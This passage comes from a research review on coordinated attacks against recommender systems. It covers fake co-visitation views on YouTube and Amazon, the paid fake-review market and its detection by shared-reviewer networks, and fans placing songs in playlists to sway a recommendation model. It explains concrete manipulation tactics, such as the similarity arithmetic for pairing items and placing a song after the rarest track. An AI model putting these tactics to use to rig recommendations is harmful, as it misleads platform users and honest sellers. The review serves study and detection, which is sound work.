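These studies compare optimised attacks with simple recipes, so they do not isolate the effect of coordination any better than the ranking experiments do. Nguyen and colleagues' study does test a group attack against two group detectors, but it does not report hit rates after removal. Their published AGAS code would make these fairly easy to measure. An evaluator could generate intact AGAS groups and sets of profiles mixed from separate runs, fix the false-alarm rate at 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and compare how much gain each kind of set retains.

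## What is known about coordinated groups on working platforms

Nearly all the hit rates in attack research come from experiments on public datasets, usually of film ratings. A working platform may not let an attacker do everything these experiments allow. People have manipulated live recommenders since at least 2002, but outsiders can rarely see how much effect this had. Most of the measurements concern star ratings and sales.

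### What a platform may not allow

The experiments generally assume that accounts are free, that the recommender soon retrains on the new data, that every action counts in full, and that the ranking depends only on past interactions. *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems* (2017), by Yang, Gong and Cai, gives some idea of how realistic these assumptions are. For three weeks they generated fake page views on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn, and recorded changes in public lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed". They kept the attacks small and reported them to the companies.

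Getting accounts took a little effort. eBay gave far more weight to views by registered users than to anonymous ones, so the researchers registered ten accounts by hand. LinkedIn asked for so much personal information that they used the accounts of five real people. A platform could go further and ask everyone for a credit card number, but Van Roy and Yan (2009), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, point out that this would drive users away from services that take no payments.

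Filler items can cost an attacker much more than accounts. If a recommender counts only purchases, an attacker using 28 accounts with 50 fillers each has to buy 1,400 items as well as the target. At $20 an item, the fillers cost $28,000. Yang and colleagues studied views because fake purchases were too expensive. But a platform that ignores views to make attacks more expensive loses information, since people view far more items than they buy.

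The lists took 24 to 48 hours to reflect new views. At that pace, the 18 rounds of AGAS would take 18 to 36 days.

Some simulations also count actions that a platform would probably ignore. In *Co-rating Attacks on Recommendation Algorithms*, Moosleitner, Specht and Zangerle (2021) had one account rate the same two films up to 100 times, but most rating systems keep only one rating per account and film. Google described a YouTube method that left out videos below a minimum popularity. Under such a rule, a film with five ratings might not be eligible for recommendation until the attackers had added many more.

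Platforms don't rely only on past interactions. Amazon's recommender also uses item features, according to *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (2023), and nobody outside Amazon has the data. On Yelp, a restaurant could appear only beside others in the same city, and some entries never moved, perhaps because businesses had paid for them.

The observations from the five sites are nearly ten years old, and companies disclose little that could update them. *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure* (He, Hollenbeck and colleagues, 2022) notes that platforms keep their detection techniques secret. RIT's *Saunders College professors co-author study on detecting fake Amazon reviews* reports that Amazon has said over 12,000 employees look for fraud on its site, but the number of employees doesn't show which accounts' actions its recommender ignores.

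The choice of algorithm can also limit the damage. For a class of recommenders that they call linear, Van Roy and Yan proved that

$$\text{distortion}\le\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{1-r},$$

where $r$ is the share of the data that comes from manipulators and $n$ is the number of products the user has already rated. Distortion measures how far the fake data changes the predicted probabilities. If the system predicts only likes and dislikes, its share of correct predictions falls by at most the square root of half the distortion. With 10% fake data and 21 ratings per user, that is about five percentage points.

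The limit holds even if the manipulators coordinate and know all the honest data, but not for nearest-neighbour methods. However, it applies to the average over many products, which a group promoting one item hardly affects. With 1% fake data and 20 ratings per user, the limit allows a loss of 1.6 points, whereas AGAS's target filled only 0.4% of the places on users' lists.

### Two books on Amazon

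In December 2002, Amazon's page for *Six Steps to Spiritual Revival*, by the American televangelist Pat Robertson, listed a sex manual for gay men among the items that other customers had shopped for. Amazon removed the link after someone reported it. The company concluded that the link did not come from "hundreds of customers going to the same items", according to *Amazon gets naughty!*, Neowin's summary of a CNET story. Moosleitner and colleagues attribute the link to a group of people who viewed both books repeatedly, but the size of the group is unknown.

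A few dozen could have been enough. In Amazon's published method, as Yang and colleagues describe it, the similarity of two items $i$ and $j$ is

$$s_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{\sqrt{w_i\,w_j}},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of people who viewed both, and $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the numbers who viewed each. Suppose that 400 people have viewed the spiritual guide and 900 have viewed another religious book, including 90 who viewed both. Their similarity is 0.15. The sex manual has had 100 viewers, none of whom looked at the guide. If 40 people now view the manual and the guide, the similarity of those two becomes 0.16, while that of the two religious books falls to 0.14. Forty people have outweighed 90 genuine readers because the manual had so few viewers to begin with.

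The forty have to agree on the guide, though. If each of them paired the manual with a different book of the same popularity, every pair would have a similarity of about 0.004, and the manual would probably not appear on any list. Here the benefit of coordination comes from everybody doing the same thing, whereas the roles in AGAS are varied. It also takes very little coordination. If the people in 2002 simply viewed the same two pages, they would count as independent profiles with a common recipe.

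Yang and colleagues later produced this effect on purpose. On YouTube, they added about 2,400 fake pairs of views every twelve hours, using a program to calculate which videos to pair with each target. After three weeks, the 20 target videos each appeared on the lists beside an average of more than 200 other videos. Those videos had over 600,000 views between them, which suggests the size of the potential audience but does not measure how many people saw the target. On Yelp, a target appeared beside an average of more than 20 restaurants.

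This is direct evidence that fake activity can change live recommendations. It does not show what coordination adds, because one program planned all the views. In simulations, the calculated pairings worked much better than pairing the target with random or the most popular items, but the researchers did not repeat that comparison on real sites.

Paid groups have also targeted recommenders. Resnick and Sami (2008) mention a side market around Digg, a site that recommended articles, where people could pay to have some of its users rate their articles highly.

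### The market in fake reviews

Paid reviews are now a much larger business. In *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, Osborne (2026) describes sellers who openly recruit reviewers, often through Facebook, and specialised websites that coordinate people or bots. Canada's Competition Bureau is investigating Amazon's marketing practices around reviews, including whether the company has a "business interest" in leaving fake ones up. The Bureau has made no finding against Amazon.

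*The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2021), published in *Marketing Science* in 2022, provides the most detailed measurements. The researchers found about 23 active Facebook groups on a typical day in 2020, with an average of 16,000 members and 568 requests for reviews per group per day. Some people belonged to several groups, so totals across groups overstate the size of the market. Research assistants picked products at random from the posts, and the team tracked about 1,500 of these products on Amazon.

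A seller typically refunds the purchase price after the reviewer has bought the product and posted five stars. About 15% of products also came with a commission, averaging $6.24. The seller chooses the product and the rating and influences the timing, but the reviewers choose their other purchases, so the content of their accounts is closer to that of independent profiles than to that of a planned group. The accounts also have real histories, so the seller does not have to pay for fillers or invent plausible tastes.

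He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, in *Exploiting Social Media for Fake Reviews* (2021), summarise what happened after sellers began recruiting.

| Outcome | Change |
|---|---|
| Average rating of new reviews | From 4.3 to 4.5 stars at the peak, fading after about two weeks |
| New reviews per week | Nearly doubled |
| Sales per week | From about 16 units to about 20 |
| Sales rank | Improved by about 16% because of the fake reviews |
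| Position in search results | Substantially higher for several weeks |
| Recommendations to other shoppers | Not measured |

Only the 16% figure is a causal estimate. Many sellers cut prices or advertised more at the same time, and every paid reviewer also buys the product, which itself raises sales. To separate out these effects, the researchers used Amazon's mass deletion of reviews in March 2020. Sellers who recruited reviewers just before or during the deletion got little or no boost in reviews, while those who recruited at other times did get a boost. Because both groups had recruited reviewers, comparing them should mostly cancel out the reviewers' own purchases.

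A better search position is the closest of these outcomes to a gain in recommendations, but search results respond to a shopper's query, whereas the hit rate counts unprompted recommendations. Amazon may also rank search results partly by average rating and number of reviews. Higher sales could lead to more recommendations later, because the recommender uses purchase data, but the study did not track whether this happened.

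The longer record shows that Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews, but only after more than 100 days on average. Most offline experiments miss both the partial deletion and the delay. If Amazon's recommender learned from the deleted reviews until they disappeared, removal came after dozens of updates, whereas in most detection experiments it comes before training.

The other effect is a backlash. Eight weeks after sellers stopped recruiting, the average rating had fallen from 4.4 to 4.1 stars, the share of one-star reviews had risen, and sales were down. A recommender that learns from ratings would take the lower ratings into account, but one that records only purchases would count each unhappy customer's purchase in the product's favor.

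### Finding buyers through their reviewers

Sellers who buy reviews mostly act separately, but they hire reviewers from the same limited pool. In a 2022 study, He and colleagues used this overlap to identify products with bought reviews. They linked two products whenever the same person had reviewed both, and measured how central each product was in the network and how closely its neighbours were connected to one another. They trained classifiers on 80% of a sample of roughly 1,500 products whose sellers were known to buy reviews and 2,714 competing products, and tested them on the rest.

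In the table, AUC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random buyer of reviews above a random competitor. Metadata includes star ratings and the time between reviews.

| Evidence | AUC | Buyers found | Competitors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 0.89 | 80% | 16% |
| Metadata | 0.87 | 75% | 14% |
| Review text | 0.86 | 56% | 7% |
| Images | 0.59 | 34% | 21% |
| All of these | 0.93 | 83% | 12% |

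He and colleagues write that the network features did best on every measure, but the text classifier flagged fewer than half as many competitors. The network features' lead over metadata is also small for a test of about 840 products. A better argument for them is that they are harder to fake, because finding reviewers whom no other seller has hired is harder than writing more convincing text. Some of the flagged competitors may have been buying reviews without the research assistants noticing, in which case the true false-alarm rates are lower.

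The team then sorted about 65,000 home and kitchen products into 20 clusters without telling the algorithm which products' sellers had bought reviews. Two clusters, with 3.4% of the products, contained about 70% of those the earlier classifier had flagged. The two results are not fully independent, because the clustering and the classifier both used the network features and would tend to agree even where both were wrong.

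Reviewers leave this trace because they work for many sellers, whereas the AGAS accounts all promote a single item. Results from the review market therefore likely overstate how easy it is to catch a group that an attacker builds for one product, and the AGAS results likely understate how easy it is to catch a commercial service that reuses its accounts.

### Fans who promote a song together

A coordinated group can also consist of real people with no intent to deceive. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, ask how much fans could help a little-known artist by each adding one song to a playlist they already own. The researchers simulated the fans by editing real playlists from a Spotify dataset of one million, then trained a public version of a model that the streaming service Deezer had used to suggest songs.

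The model learns which songs tend to follow which, so the new song's position in the playlist matters. In one strategy, each fan puts it directly after the rarest song in the playlist. Few other songs have followed that rare song, so a single placement can make the new song a leading suggestion. At a random position, the new song usually competes with songs that have followed the same music many times.

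The target song was not in the data before the experiment, so it started with no recommendations. The study reports amplification, which is the share of test playlists for which the model recommends the song divided by the share of playlists that fans edited. Multiplying amplification by the share of edited playlists gives the recommendation rate, shown here per thousand test playlists.

| Playlists edited | Random position | After the rarest song |
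|---|---|---|
| 0.02% (about 200) | 0 | 4.6 |
| 0.1% (about 1,000) | 3.4 | 16.4 |
| 0.2% (about 2,000) | 8.6 | 21.5 |

With 200 playlists, careful placement brought some recommendations, while random placement brought none. Careful placement brought nearly five times as many recommendations as random placement with 1,000 playlists, and two and a half times as many with 2,000. The difference was about 13 per thousand in both of the larger groups. Results varied considerably between the five runs, but not enough to explain these gaps.

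Baumann and Mendler-Dünner call this strategy coordinated because the fans agree on a song and a method. But each fan can follow the method by looking up how popular each song is, without knowing what any other fan has done, so the profiles are independent. The strategy's advantage over random placement therefore measures the value of a better placement rule.

Their second strategy does require joint planning. The fans pool their playlists, find the song that occurs most often, and put the new song directly before it wherever it appears. They then repeat this with the remaining playlists. This concentrates their effort on a few musical contexts, much as the viewers of the two books concentrated on one pair. The strategy achieved little until the group controlled about 0.1% of playlists, but it outperformed the rarest-song strategy in larger groups. When the group controlled 2% of playlists,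 or about 20,000, the amplification was about 10, so the model recommended the song for roughly one test playlist in five.

In this case, joint planning did worse than a good independent rule in small groups and better in large ones. Comparing these two strategies is a fairer way to measure the effect of coordination than comparing either with random placement, although the two strategies also target different kinds of songs.

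The rarest-song strategy depends on knowing which songs are rare. A group with 1% of playlists that used stream counts from Spotify's website kept over 85% of the amplification it would have had with complete data, and a group with 0.1% kept about half. The effect also weakened if the model's training stopped early. Spotify's own system may weigh other signals, so these rates cannot be assumed to apply to it. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner found no sign that anyone was using such methods in the playlists, which date from 2010 to 2017.

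### Measuring a group's effect on a live recommender

None of these studies compares a coordinated group with the same number of independent accounts on a live recommender. Outsiders can run part of such a test. *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation* (2021) found that a single click on an anti-vaccine book could fill an account's Amazon homepage with similar books. This finding shows how an account's actions change its own recommendations, but a shilling attack has to change the recommendations other users see.

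Auditors cannot normally see other people's recommendation lists, so Yang and colleagues opened 25 YouTube accounts to act as the audience. The target reached more of these accounts as the number of fake views grew. However, 25 accounts are far too few to compare two kinds of attack. If the target reached 40 in every thousand users, as in the best AGAS result, it would appear on an average of one list out of 25.

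A platform could compare coordinated groups with separate attackers without staging an attack, by using its existing records of groups that its investigators have caught. It could train its recommender once with a group's activity and once without, and count how many genuine users would have seen the target item in each case. It could then repeat the test with the group replaced by the same number of fake accounts from separate attacks on similar items, changing only which item those accounts promote. The groups it has caught may be less skilful than those it has missed, so the result would probably understate what the best groups achieve.

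Osborne recommends that regulators require platforms to report on fake reviews and how they detect them. Measuring how much coordination adds would require the number of accounts in each group, how long they were active, and how often the platform recommended the target with and without them, not just totals of deleted reviews.
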